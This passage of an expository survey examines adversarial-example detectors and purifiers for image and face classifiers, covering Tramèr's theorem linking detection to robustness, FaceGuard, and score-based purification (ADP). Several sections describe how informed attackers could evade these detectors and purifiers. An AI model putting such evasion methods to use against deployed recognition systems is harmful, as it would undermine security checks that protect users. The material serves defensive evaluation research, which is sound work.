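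The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The theorem also applies to average performance. If the rejecting system is robust for 75% of inputs at ε, the classifier is robust for at least 75% of them at ε/2, and its clean accuracy is at least as high.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A designer can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a rejecting system robust at ε by refusing any input within ε/2 of a point the classifier labels differently. This system also refuses clean inputs near a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy may be no better than the classifier's robust accuracy. Allowing a defence to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the size of perturbation it can withstand, if computing time is unlimited.

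A purify-if-flagged system doesn't get this benefit because it always returns a label. Under the theorem it is an ordinary classifier, so its results should be compared with those of other classifiers at the same distance.

### A test for implausible claims

The new classifier is usually impractical because the search is too large. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could take only two settings, there would be more than 10⁹⁰⁰ combinations. A faster search might miss the accepted points. So the theorem does not show that a good detector is impossible, or that having one would produce a usable robust classifier.

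Tramèr uses this construction to judge whether claims about detectors are credible. It needs no more training data than the original detector did, and he argues that a shortage of data currently limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. An exceptionally robust classifier would therefore be surprising even if it were slow. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier he considered had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. Someone who claims 90% at 8/255 for a system that can reject inputs is in effect claiming 90% at 4/255 for a slow classifier.

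He applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another claimed good results on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could often replace one genuine digit with another. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as covering all attacks.

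Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the theorem closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with a certified accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a system that can reject inputs with 37% at 8/255.

### What a detector can still do

The theorem is about worst-case attacks. A detector that takes little compute could still catch most attacks by people who do not know about it, as the digit classifier with the extra class did. It could also catch crude, large perturbations. But being robust at a large distance is much harder than catching typical attacks of that size, because an attacker allowed large perturbations can also use small or carefully shaped ones.

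The theorem counts every refusal of an attacked input as a success, however slight the perturbation. Chen and colleagues extend the converse to cases where some refusals count as errors. Suppose that refusing an input is an error if its perturbation is no larger than αε. For two classes, they show that a system that refuses everything within δε of a decision boundary does at least as well as a classifier robust at

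ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If α is zero, the classifier has to be robust only at ε/2, as in Tramèr's result. If α is 1/4, so that refusals within a quarter of the budget count as errors, it has to be robust at 5ε/8. If all refusals count as errors, it has to be robust at the full ε, and the option to reject doesn't help. So a detector helps less when users need answers to slightly perturbed inputs.

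Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, used Tramèr's converse to design a defence. Their system uses the unlabelled test images to choose its model, and it can also reject inputs. On CIFAR-10 it had a robust accuracy of 73.9% at 8/255, which they compare with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same distance. This comparison favours the system that can reject. Tramèr's theorem does not cover a model that adapts to its test images, but by the same logic the system should arguably be compared with a classifier at 4/255, where robust accuracy was already about 79%.

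The theorem does not cover some other settings, such as adversarial patches (visible blocks of altered pixels). Its proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, and Tramèr notes that the usual measure for patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed, does not. Patch defences have had mixed results. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a defence called PAD held up against adaptive attacks, while another, SAC, was easy to bypass. The paper attributes PAD's success partly to a complex model that makes the attacker's calculations hard. As with diffusion purifiers, a better attack may overcome this difficulty.

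The theorem also doesn't account for limits on computing power. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers who can send any input, not only slightly altered ones, when both sides have limited computing resources. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all much weaker attackers or a single attack that beats all much weaker defenders, where "much weaker" means having roughly the square root of the other side's resources. An earlier version of the work, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), proved that detecting attacks and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification. For tasks with many acceptable answers, it used cryptographic assumptions to construct a case in which a defender can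 answer correctly but cannot detect the attack.

### Detectors in 2026

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, try to make certified detection fast enough to use. Their detector looks at the classifier's margin, which is the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores. If a constant L limits how quickly the scores can change as the image changes, then for an attacked image x̂ within an L2 distance ε of a clean image x,

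margin(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε − margin(x).

An attacker with a small budget can push an image over a decision boundary but not far beyond it. Since the clean image's margin cannot be negative, a system that rejects every input with a margin of √2 · L · ε or less catches every successful attack within the budget, including attacks designed to evade it.

Many clean images also have small margins, which causes false alarms. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 0.5, one of Zhang and colleagues' detectors flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. The detector therefore became usable mainly because the classifier became more robust, much as Tramèr's converse suggests. L is also unknown for most ordinary networks, so the detectors have to estimate it. On the CIFAR-10 network they rejected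 every attack within the budget, but the formal guarantee covered only 62–82% of those attacks. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about larger perturbations, which can move an image well past the boundary and give it a large margin. Their detector is therefore least dependable against the large perturbations that MagNet's detectors were meant to catch.

A detector can also look for suspicious sequences of queries. Tramèr's construction does not cover this kind of detector because it treats each input separately. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack beat such a detector only by adding a lot of noise, and argues that this defeats the attack's purpose. That is true if a person will see the image, but an attacker targeting an automated system may only need the image to get the wrong label.

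Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested a detector against attackers who knew how it worked. The detector is a second network that checks the classifier's label, and it was trained on attacks designed to fool both networks. It flagged about 5.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images and missed 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier at 8/255. The older detectors they attacked in the same way did substantially worse. The new detector still falls well short of what Tramèr's converse allows, since a classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would give a slow detector that fails on at most 21% of images at 8/255.

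The detector was trained only on L-infinity attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far used an L2 attack with a limit of 3.0, about 96% of the attacked images went undetected. That limit is six times the usual L2 budget and allowed much larger changes to the images than the L-infinity tests did, but the larger changes did not make the attacks easier to detect.

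## How FaceGuard purifies only the faces it flags

FaceGuard is a purify-if-flagged system for face recognition. Its detector lets unflagged faces through unchanged, which protects legitimate users from the purifier. Deb and colleagues released the design in November 2020 and revised it in April 2021. In their tests, it barely harmed recognition of real faces, but none of the attackers knew about the detector.

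### Face verification

A face verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person. One is usually a photograph on file, and the other, called the probe, comes from someone the system has to check. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system then compares the two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity,

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

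which runs from −1 to 1, and accepts the pair if s is above a threshold.

With a lower threshold, the system accepts more genuine pairs but also more pairs showing different people. Researchers therefore fix the false accept rate, the share of pairs showing different people that are accepted, and report the true accept rate, the share of genuine pairs accepted. Deb and colleagues fix the false accept rate at 0.1%. For ArcFace, the recognition system they protect, this puts the threshold at 0.36 on LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), a standard set of face photographs.

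Purification can lock out a legitimate user by lowering this score. If a genuine pair scores 0.40 and smoothing the face lowers the score to 0.34, the system rejects the user. Small details matter more in face recognition than in telling cats from dogs, because they distinguish one person from another. According to *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024), older purification methods such as randomised blurring usually reduce accuracy, and the noise that diffusion purifiers add can change or obscure facial features.

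Voice recognition has the same problem. *Scalable Ensemble-based Detection Method against Adversarial Attacks for speaker verification* (2023) compared purifiers that regenerate the speech, add noise, remove noise, filter the signal or store it more coarsely. None removed the adversarial noise while preserving the system's performance on genuine recordings.

FaceGuard defends against obfuscation, in which attackers alter their own photographs so that the system fails to recognise them, perhaps to avoid a watch list. Deb and colleagues did not test the opposite attack, impersonation, in which the altered photograph matches another person. Under obfuscation, an attacked pair should still match, so the true accept rate measures performance on both real and attacked faces.

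### Training three networks together

Detectors that learn from known attacks often miss new ones. Deb and colleagues trained an ordinary two-class network on three attacks that use the recognition system's gradients. It distinguished real faces from those attacks with 92% to 95% accuracy, but scored 50.00% on an attack that warps the face and 50.21% on one that edits features such as the eyes and mouth. The test sets were half real and half attacked, so the last two scores are no better than guessing.

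FaceGuard instead produces its own training attacks. A generator network takes a real face x and a list of random numbers z, and outputs a perturbation G(x, z), which the system adds to the face. Four terms in the generator's training objective control the result:

- The obfuscation term is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered faces, which the generator learns to reduce. It has ten times the weight of the obfuscation-free terms below.
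- The size term, max(ε, ‖G(x, z)‖₂), penalises a perturbation only for the part of its L2 size above ε.
- The diversity term rewards the generator for producing different perturbations of the same face from different random numbers.
- The realism term uses another network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered faces from real ones. The generator learns to produce faces that the discriminator accepts as real.

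The detector is a small network that learns to output 0 for real faces and 1 for faces altered by the generator. The purifier estimates the perturbation in an altered face and subtracts it. It is trained to restore the original embedding, stay close to the original pixels, make small changes and produce a face that the detector scores as real.

These networks train together, so the detector keeps getting new perturbations as the generator changes. When Deb and colleagues instead trained a detector on the output of a pretrained generator, its accuracy on six outside attacks averaged 69.37%, compared with 99.81% for the full method. Removing the diversity term from the full method lowered the average to 98.23%.

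The discriminator and the detector do nearly the same job, but the generator is trained to fool only the discriminator. Deb and colleagues also tried training the generator against the detector itself. Average accuracy fell to 75.25%, and accuracy on AdvFaces, the attack that did the most damage to ArcFace, fell to 50.00%. They had expected this, because a generator that succeeds completely leaves no difference for the detector to find. FaceGuard's detector therefore works well partly because the generator is not trained to evade it.

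### The detector's errors

Deb and colleagues trained FaceGuard on 494,414 photographs from the CASIA-WebFace dataset and tested it on 9,164 LFW photographs of 1,680 people. They attacked each test photograph in six ways. Three of the attacks use gradients, including the one-step and many-step methods already described. Of the others, AdvFaces uses a network to alter the eyes, nose and mouth, SemanticAdv edits facial attributes, and GFLM warps the shape of the face. They used none of these six attacks in training. They also trained FaceGuard with FaceNet, a different recognition system from the ArcFace used in the test.

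The detector's score runs from 0 to 1, and FaceGuard purifies any face that scores above 0.5. Deb and colleagues report that the detector flagged 28 of the 9,164 real faces, a false alarm rate of 0.31%, and missed 46 of the 54,984 attacked faces, a miss rate of 0.08%. The false alarms tended to be faces in extreme poses, while the missed attacks tended to be on faces partly covered, for example by a hat.

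GFLM accounted for 44 of the 46 misses and AdvFaces for the other two. GFLM warps faces, but FaceGuard's generator can only add a pattern to the pixels, so the detector never trained on warped faces. This may explain why it missed GFLM more often. GFLM also changed the photographs more than any other attack. Its average structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1, was 0.55, compared with 0.71 to 0.91 for the other five. The larger change was not easier to detect, as with the L2 attack on Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector.

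Raising the threshold could not remove all the false alarms without risking more missed adversarial faces. Four of the wrongly flagged real faces scored 0.67, 0.77, 0.96 and 0.99, so the threshold would have to be near 1 to avoid flagging the last two. The two missed AdvFaces images scored 0.42 and 0.28.

FaceGuard's average accuracy was lower on two other sets of faces, at 98.73% on CelebA and 99.35% on FFHQ. These averages give equal weight to real and attacked faces, so the false alarm and miss rates on CelebA add up to about 2.5%. The false alarm rate alone could be as high as about 2.5%, which would be eight times the rate on LFW.

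Deb and colleagues used the same threshold of 0.5 for every detector they compared with FaceGuard. Some of them scored little better than chance but might have done better with thresholds chosen to give each the same false alarm rate. Later work has continued to train on artificial perturbations. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* makes them from real faces, and *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports better results than many earlier detectors of adversarial faces.

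### Recognition of real and attacked faces

Deb and colleagues measured recognition by comparing all 484,514 genuine pairs in the test set, then repeating the comparison with each of the six attacks applied to the probe. They also tested five other purifiers: MagNet; DefenseGAN, which uses a generative model; Feature Distillation, which is based on JPEG compression; and two kinds of autoencoder, NRP and A-VAE. The third column of the table gives each loss on real pairs as a number of rejections.

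| Defence | Real pairs accepted | Additional real pairs rejected | Attacked pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.82% | – | 34.27% |
| MagNet | 94.47% | about 25,900 | 38.32% |
| DefenseGAN | 96.78% | about 14,700 | 39.21% |
| Feature Distillation | 94.64% | about 25,100 | 41.77% |
| NRP | 97.54% | about 11,000 | 61.44% |
| A-VAE | 93.71% | about 29,600 | 51.99% |
| FaceGuard | 99.81% | about 50 | 77.46% |

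MagNet's loss of 5.35 percentage points is large for a system that people use every day. The undefended system rejects about one genuine pair in 550, and MagNet raises that to about one in 18. FaceGuard barely changes the undefended rate.

The 25,900 additional rejections involve at most 1,680 people, the total in the test set, and some people count more than others. If everyone had the same number of photographs, there would be about 41,000 pairs, even counting each pair twice so that either photograph can be the probe. The actual number is almost twelve times higher, so a few heavily photographed people must supply a large share of the pairs. A purifier that damaged their photographs would look much worse in this test than one that damaged other people's.

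The attacks varied in strength. Without a defence, ArcFace accepted only 0.17% of the pairs attacked with AdvFaces but 70.05% of those attacked with SemanticAdv. Deb and colleagues give FaceGuard's true accept rate only as an average over the six attacks, so it is unclear how well the purifier worked against the strongest attacks.

### How much of the difference comes from the detector

The comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of the detector, because FaceGuard also uses a different purifier from the other five systems, which purify every face. The other purifiers may also have been at a disadvantage. Deb and colleagues ran the published code for each and changed only the training data, although MagNet was designed for images of about 30 by 30 pixels and these faces were 160 by 160.

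The results for adversarial training are another reason for caution. Four adversarially trained versions of ArcFace accepted only 11% to 18% of attacked pairs, compared with 34.27% for ArcFace with no defence. Deb and colleagues attribute this to the effect of adversarial training on ArcFace's embeddings. But a defence that makes a system about half as good at resisting attacks may be badly adapted to the task, and the same could be true of some of the purifiers.

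A cleaner test would run FaceGuard's own purifier on every real face, with the detector switched off. Deb and colleagues do not report such a test. The purifier was trained only on attacked faces, so its training included no examples that it should leave unchanged. Its objective discourages large changes, but the purifier could still do considerable harm to real faces.

The published figures suggest that purification made FaceGuard reject roughly 3% of the real pairs it affected. The detector flagged 0.31% of real faces, and if those faces appeared in an average number of pairs, about 1,480 pairs had a purified probe. FaceGuard rejected about 50 more real pairs than the undefended system. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true number of extra rejections could be anywhere from almost none to nearly 100, or 0 to about 6.5% of the 1,480. NRP's loss of 2.3 points and MagNet's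 of 5.35 both fall within that range. The flagged faces were also unusual, since many were in extreme poses. So there is no good evidence that FaceGuard's purifier harms real faces less than the others do, and its loss might be about as large if it ran on all of them.

Even if this estimate is wrong and purification ruins every real face it touches, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.31% would limit the loss to about 0.3 percentage points, again assuming that the flagged faces appear in an average number of pairs. That is much less than the loss from any of the five purifiers. If the detector worked equally well in front of MagNet, and MagNet harmed the flagged faces at its usual rate, the 25,900 additional rejections would fall to about 80. On CelebA, the false alarm rate could be as high as 2.5%, so the limit would be no better than the 2.28 points that NRP lost on LFW without a detector.

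On attacked faces, by contrast, the detector adds almost nothing to FaceGuard's score. It flags 99.92% of them, so a system that purified every face with the same purifier would accept about the same share, 77.46%. Nearly all of the remaining 22.54% are faces the purifier failed to repair. An operator could instead use the detector to refuse flagged faces or send them to a human examiner. Against these six attacks, that would catch more than 99.9% of attacked photographs but inconvenience about one legitimate user in 330.

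### Small and large perturbations

Deb and colleagues varied the size of the perturbation by setting ε to 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25. They made the attacked faces with FaceGuard's own generator and measured both detection and recognition. As already described, larger perturbations were easier to detect but harder to repair.

Repair seems to have declined modestly over this range. In their appendix, Deb and colleagues report that the purifier maintained recognition as the perturbations grew, and that the detector scored most of the purified faces as real. They credit the part of the purifier's training that rewards it for producing faces the detector accepts.

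The "excessive" perturbations were still small by the usual standards. The formulas imply that ε is an L2 distance on the [0,1] scale. Changing every value in a 160-by-160 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 8.7, seven times the largest ε in the experiment. The size term in training discourages perturbations above ε but doesn't forbid them, so the actual sizes may have been somewhat larger. Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about brute-force attacks.

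It also favours the purifier, which had trained on this generator's perturbations. Deb and colleagues compared the pattern the purifier removed with the pattern the generator had added, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. They note that a high similarity might mean the purifier had memorised how to undo its own generator's perturbations and would do worse on unfamiliar attacks. The similarity was higher when the perturbation was confined to part of the face. Slight changes spread over the whole face were harder to remove, and the one-step and many-step gradient attacks make this kind of change.

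Purification can make an altered photograph match the original again without fully restoring the face. In one FaceGuard example, an AdvFaces attack reduced the similarity between a photograph and its altered copy to 0.30, and purification raised it to 0.62. That is well above the match threshold of 0.36 but far below the 1.00 the photograph would score against itself.

FaceGuard gains less than MagNet from the trade-off between detection and repair because it doesn't purify adversarial faces its detector misses and can't reject flagged faces it fails to repair. MagNet, however, is weaker against perturbations of intermediate size.

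### Attackers who know about the detector

All six attacks were preprocessor-blind, so the 99.81% detection accuracy and 77.46% true accept rate apply only to attackers who do not know FaceGuard is in use.

An informed attacker can beat FaceGuard in two ways. One is to keep the detector's score below 0.5, so that the altered face goes to ArcFace without being purified. The other is to let the detector flag the face but use a perturbation that survives purification. Either is enough, whereas an attacker facing MagNet has to evade the detectors and survive the reformer with the same image. If a perturbation as effective as those from AdvFaces could evade FaceGuard's detector, ArcFace would accept almost none of the attacked pairs.

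Attackers could realistically evade the detector, since informed attackers have beaten many similar ones. The version of FaceGuard whose generator trained against the detector provides less direct evidence of this risk. Its detector failed against attacks that were not trying to evade it, so the result shows that the training broke down but doesn't measure how hard the finished detector would be to evade.

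The purifier may be vulnerable too. It is a single network with no random steps, so an attacker who has a copy can calculate exactly how a change to the photograph will affect the purified result. Recent tests on voice recordings suggest how much this can matter. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. When attackers optimised their recordings through the purifier, this rate ranged from 9.35% with the most resistant purifier to 53.30% with the least resistant. It was 69.35% for attacks on the undefended system.

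The same tests suggest that purifying only some inputs may have an advantage, because an attacker who does not know whether a system will purify an input may prepare the wrong attack. Recordings that attackers had optimised through a purifier did much less damage to the bare verification system than recordings optimised against that system directly, with equal error rates of 1.20% to 14.60% compared with 69.35%. For two of the seven defences, though, the recordings optimised through the purifier did slightly more damage without it than with it. FaceGuard's detector also gives the same photograph the same score every time, so an attacker with a copy of the detector can check in advance whether FaceGuard will purify a photograph.

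## How a detector changed the accuracy of a score-based purifier

Yoon and colleagues (2021) tested an image purifier, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), with and without its detector, a comparison that is missing for FaceGuard. On CIFAR-10, adding the detector recovered almost all the clean accuracy lost to purification and hardly changed robust accuracy. But the gain in clean accuracy seems too large to be consistent with other numbers in the paper, and robust accuracy was measured against a single attack that did not try to fool the detector.

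### The score network and the purifier

The score of an image x is ∇ₓ log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the image. It gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels would make the image more typical most quickly. Nobody knows p(x) for natural images, but a network can learn the score by learning to remove noise. Yoon and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a clean image x to get a noisy image x̃, then trained a network s to minimise

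(1 / 2σ⁴) ‖x̃ + σ² s(x̃) − x‖².

The error is smallest when adding σ² s(x̃) to the noisy image gives back the clean one. Training covered 232 noise levels, from ones that hide the image completely to ones too faint to see, and required no attacked images.

To classify an input, ADP takes three steps:

1. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel value, on the [0,1] scale.
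2. It moves the noisy image along the score up to ten times, using xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + αₜ₋₁ s(xₜ₋₁), where α is the step size.
3. It does this ten times with fresh noise, runs the classifier on all ten results and averages the probabilities. The label with the highest average wins.

ADP chooses each step size by making a tiny trial move and measuring how much the score changes, which indicates how noisy the image still is. Earlier purifiers of this kind added randomness at every step and typically needed more than 1,000 steps.

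The first step adds noise to swamp the attacker's perturbation. Noise of 0.25 on 3,072 values has an L2 size of about 14, eight times that of the largest perturbation possible under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The noise also makes the input look more like the images the score network was trained on. Yoon and colleagues chose 0.25 using a rule of thumb based on the typical distance between two images in the dataset.

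### What the noise costs

Yoon and colleagues measured the trade-off between too little noise and too much by running ADP without a detector at eight noise levels. The undefended classifier has a clean accuracy of 95.80%. The informed attack in the table is BPDA with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the attack's calculations over 15 random draws of the noise to account for the purifier's randomness. The paper describes the attack budget as an L2 distance in one place, but its tables and conference slides give an L-infinity distance of 8/255.

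| Noise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, informed attack (BPDA with EOT) | Robust accuracy, preprocessor-blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 6.08% | 66.94% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 41.06% | 87.13% |
| 0.15 | 90.36% | 57.73% | 86.34% |
| 0.20 | 86.80% | 67.36% | 85.74% |
| 0.25 | 86.14% | 70.01% | 83.93% |
| 0.30 | 80.98% | 69.06% | 78.89% |
| 0.35 | 79.44% | 69.70% | 77.54% |
| 0.40 | 77.41% | 69.67% | 75.80% |

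Against the informed attack, robust accuracy rises steeply up to a noise level of 0.25 and then levels off, while clean accuracy keeps falling. So 0.25 is a sensible choice, but it lowers clean accuracy by 9.66 points.

The best noise level against the blind attack is 0.10, which lowers clean accuracy by only 2.71 points. A designer who expected only blind attackers could use that level on every image, and a detector could then recover at most 2.71 points. A detector can help much more when the purifier has to withstand informed attackers, since only they make heavy noise necessary, but those attackers might also know how to evade the detector.

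The detector could help even more on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where full noise reduced clean accuracy from 79.86% to 60.66%. Yoon and colleagues give no CIFAR-100 results with the detector.

### The detector

The detector reuses the score network to calculate ‖s(x)‖, the Euclidean length of the score, before ADP adds any noise. Attacked images should have longer scores than clean ones. If the length is above 25, ADP adds the full noise of 0.25. Otherwise, it adds 0.05. As the paper's appendix describes it, this purify-if-flagged system still purifies unflagged images, but lightly.

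| System on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, full noise on every image | 86.14% | 70.01% |
| ADP with the detector | 95.74% | 69.85% |

The detector reduces the loss of clean accuracy from 9.66 percentage points to 0.06. Robust accuracy falls by 0.16 points, which is small enough to be chance.

Yoon and colleagues show histograms of the score lengths but do not report a false alarm rate or a miss rate. The noise sweep allows a rough estimate of the miss rate. A missed image gets noise of 0.05, at which ADP correctly labels 6.08% of images under the informed attack and 66.94% under the blind one. A loss of 0.16 points would mean that the detector missed about 0.25% of attacked images if accuracy on missed images matched the first figure, or about 5% if it matched the second. Either miss rate would be a good result for the detector against an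 attack that is not designed to keep the score short.

### A clean accuracy that is hard to explain

The reported clean accuracy of 95.74% is also hard to reconcile with the noise sweep. If the detector flagged no clean images, all of them would get noise of 0.05, and accuracy should be 93.35%, which is 2.39 points lower. False alarms should lower it further, because full noise does more damage. To close the gap, the detector would have to flag only the images that are misclassified after light noise but classified correctly after full noise, and there are unlikely to be enough of them.

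One possible explanation is that the tested system did not purify unflagged images at all. Their accuracy would then be the undefended 95.80%, and a false alarm rate of about 0.6% would account for the remaining 0.06 points. This fits remarks by Yoon and colleagues that their algorithm will not purify an attacked image with a short score and that detection prevents unnecessary purification.

In their tests on blurred photographs, however, adding the detector lowered accuracy. On images with simulated motion blur, the undefended classifier was right 78.51% of the time, ADP with full noise 76.21%, and ADP with the detector 74.13%. Images that were out of focus or had zoom blur followed the same pattern. A system that left some images alone and fully purified the rest would normally score between the first two figures. A score below both suggests that many of the blurred images got a light purification,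 which made them harder to classify than full purification or none would have.

The step sizes may also have differed between experiments. When Yoon and colleagues tested ADP without added noise against attacks, they tuned the step sizes by hand, and clean accuracy was 90.60%. In the tests on corrupted photographs, they used automatic step sizes, and ADP without noise reached 94.44% accuracy on artificially brightened images, almost the same as the undefended classifier. Step sizes alone can therefore probably shift clean accuracy by a few points.

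If the system purified unflagged images lightly, with the settings used in the noise sweep, the detector's real gain would be about 7.2 points instead of 9.6, which is still large. If the system left them unpurified, the gain would be 9.6 points, but any attack the detector missed would reach an unprotected classifier, whose accuracy under the blind attack was 0.00%.

### The attack missing from the comparison

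Yoon and colleagues designed an attack that tries to keep the score short while causing a wrong label. At each step, it changes the image by

α · (½ sign(s(x)) + ½ sign(∇ₓL)),

where L is the classifier's loss and α is 2/255. The first term makes the image more typical, and the second makes the classifier more wrong.

ADP without the detector had a robust accuracy of 70.61% against this attack, about the same as against BPDA. But a short score does little to help an attacker in that version, because every image gets full noise. Score length matters when there is a detector, and Yoon and colleagues report only the BPDA result for that version. They note that attacked images usually have longer scores than natural ones "except for joint attacks", their name for this attack and a similar one. The detector would therefore probably treat many images from joint attacks as clean.

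How much harm this would do is uncertain. The attack calculates its second term from the bare classifier, so the nearest comparison is the blind attack at a noise level of 0.05, which left ADP 66.94% accurate. This attack might do less damage than that, because half its effort goes into shortening the score. A better attack would keep the score short while using BPDA and EOT to get past the light purification. BPDA reduced ADP's accuracy to 6.08% at a noise level of 0.05. An attacker who could do both within a budget of 8/255 might therefore reduce accuracy far below the reported 69.85%, as happened to MagNet once attackers optimised against its detectors and reformer together.

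The detector also undermines a mathematical guarantee. Because ADP adds Gaussian noise to every image, it counts as a form of randomised smoothing, a method that can certify that no small perturbation will change a label. The guarantee holds for any perturbation with an L2 size below

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely labels under the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the two labels have probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.32 at full noise and 0.064 at a fifth of it. The proof also assumes that the noise level is the same for the original image and the attacked one. With the detector, a slight perturbation can push the score across the threshold and change the noise level, so the guarantee no longer follows.

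### Stronger attacks on the purifier

Later tests roughly halved the purifier's robust accuracy. ADP's purifier consists of repeated passes through an ordinary neural network, so attacking it doesn't require BPDA's shortcut. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, therefore calculated the gradients through the whole purifier, averaging over 200 draws of the noise at each of ten attack steps. Robust accuracy fell to 33.7%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, independently measured 66.91% against BPDA and 33.48% against an attack that used the purifier's own gradients.

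The original paper contained a warning of this. Without added noise, ADP scored 76.87% against BPDA but only 47.6% against SPSA, an attack that has no access to the system's internals and estimates the gradients by sending it many slightly different images. BPDA does have that access and should have done more damage, so the attack probably made poor use of it. Averaging over more noise draws also made BPDA stronger, cutting ADP's score from 70.01% with 15 draws to 67.60% with 50.

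Croce and colleagues tested the purifier without its detector, but the detector is unlikely to help much against their attack. An attacked image that the detector flags goes through the same purifier at the same noise level that the attack was designed to beat, and one that it misses gets weaker purification. The robust accuracy of ADP with the detector is therefore probably no higher than about 34%, and could be much lower if an attacker can keep the norm of the score small enough to avoid detection. These results don't affect the gain in clean accuracy, which doesn't depend on the attack, but they do lower the estimate of the robust accuracy that the detector was supposed to preserve.

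### Computing time

Croce and colleagues found that ADP took 176 times as long as the classifier alone. For each image, ADP needs ten passes through the classifier and up to 200 through the score network, because each of its ten runs has ten steps and every step includes a trial move.

In the appendix's description, the detector changes only the amount of noise. An unflagged image still goes through all ten runs, so the detector adds a pass through the score network and saves little or no computation. If the system instead skipped purification for unflagged images, each would need only one pass through the score network and one through the classifier. That could avoid most of the purification work, since most inputs to most systems are benign. It is unclear which of these ADP does, and the choice affects both its computation and its accuracy.

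### Photographs that nobody has attacked

Fog, camera shake and poor compression can make an image unusual. Yoon and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives the average accuracy for each group of corruptions.

| System | All | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 71.89% | 42.37% | 72.74% | 86.23% | 78.83% |
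| ADP, full noise | 77.45% | 84.68% | 75.52% | 77.98% | 73.42% |
| ADP with the detector | 78.96% | 84.57% | 71.76% | 84.34% | 76.60% |
| ADP, no added noise | 80.49% | 84.58% | 73.12% | 86.39% | 78.89% |

The detector raised the overall average by 1.51 points. The true gain may be nearer 1.1, because the separate full-noise results for the four kinds of weather average 79.54%, while the published average is 77.98%.

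The average combines large changes in both directions. Full purification reduced accuracy on foggy images from 87.94% to 62.99%, and adding the detector brought it back up to 76.47%. On images blurred as if through frosted glass, full purification raised accuracy from 50.41% to 66.19%, but adding the detector lowered it to 58.68%.

These results suggest that the detector mainly responds to fine-grained noise. On images with added Gaussian noise, ADP scored 84.87% without the detector and 84.86% with it, so the detector probably flagged nearly all of them. Blur removes fine detail, which may be why many blurred images seem to have passed as clean. Flagging a corrupted image helps only if heavy purification can repair the corruption. Flagging a noisy image is a false alarm, since nobody attacked it, but it is useful here because the undefended classifier was right on only 32.94% of the noisy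 images.

On corrupted images, ADP did best without added noise or a detector. Yoon and colleagues explain that corruptions, unlike attacks, are not limited in size, so Gaussian noise does not reliably mask them. An operator worried only about natural corruption would do better to train the classifier on varied images, since classifiers trained that way scored about 89%.

### Adjusting the noise for each image

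ADP's detector makes an all-or-nothing choice based on a single measurement of the score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, argue that one score is too little information to identify attacks reliably. They instead average the scores of several noisy copies of the image.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, use this average to set the amount of noise for each image on a sliding scale. They applied the method to diffusion purifiers. Their formula is

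t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(e(x) − μ) / 20)),

where e(x) is the length of the averaged score, μ is its mean over 5,000 clean images, t* is the purifier's usual noise level and b is a small addition that allows very suspicious images to get more than the usual amount. An image with an average score gets half the maximum. One that scores 40 above the average gets 88% of it, and one that scores 40 below gets 12%.

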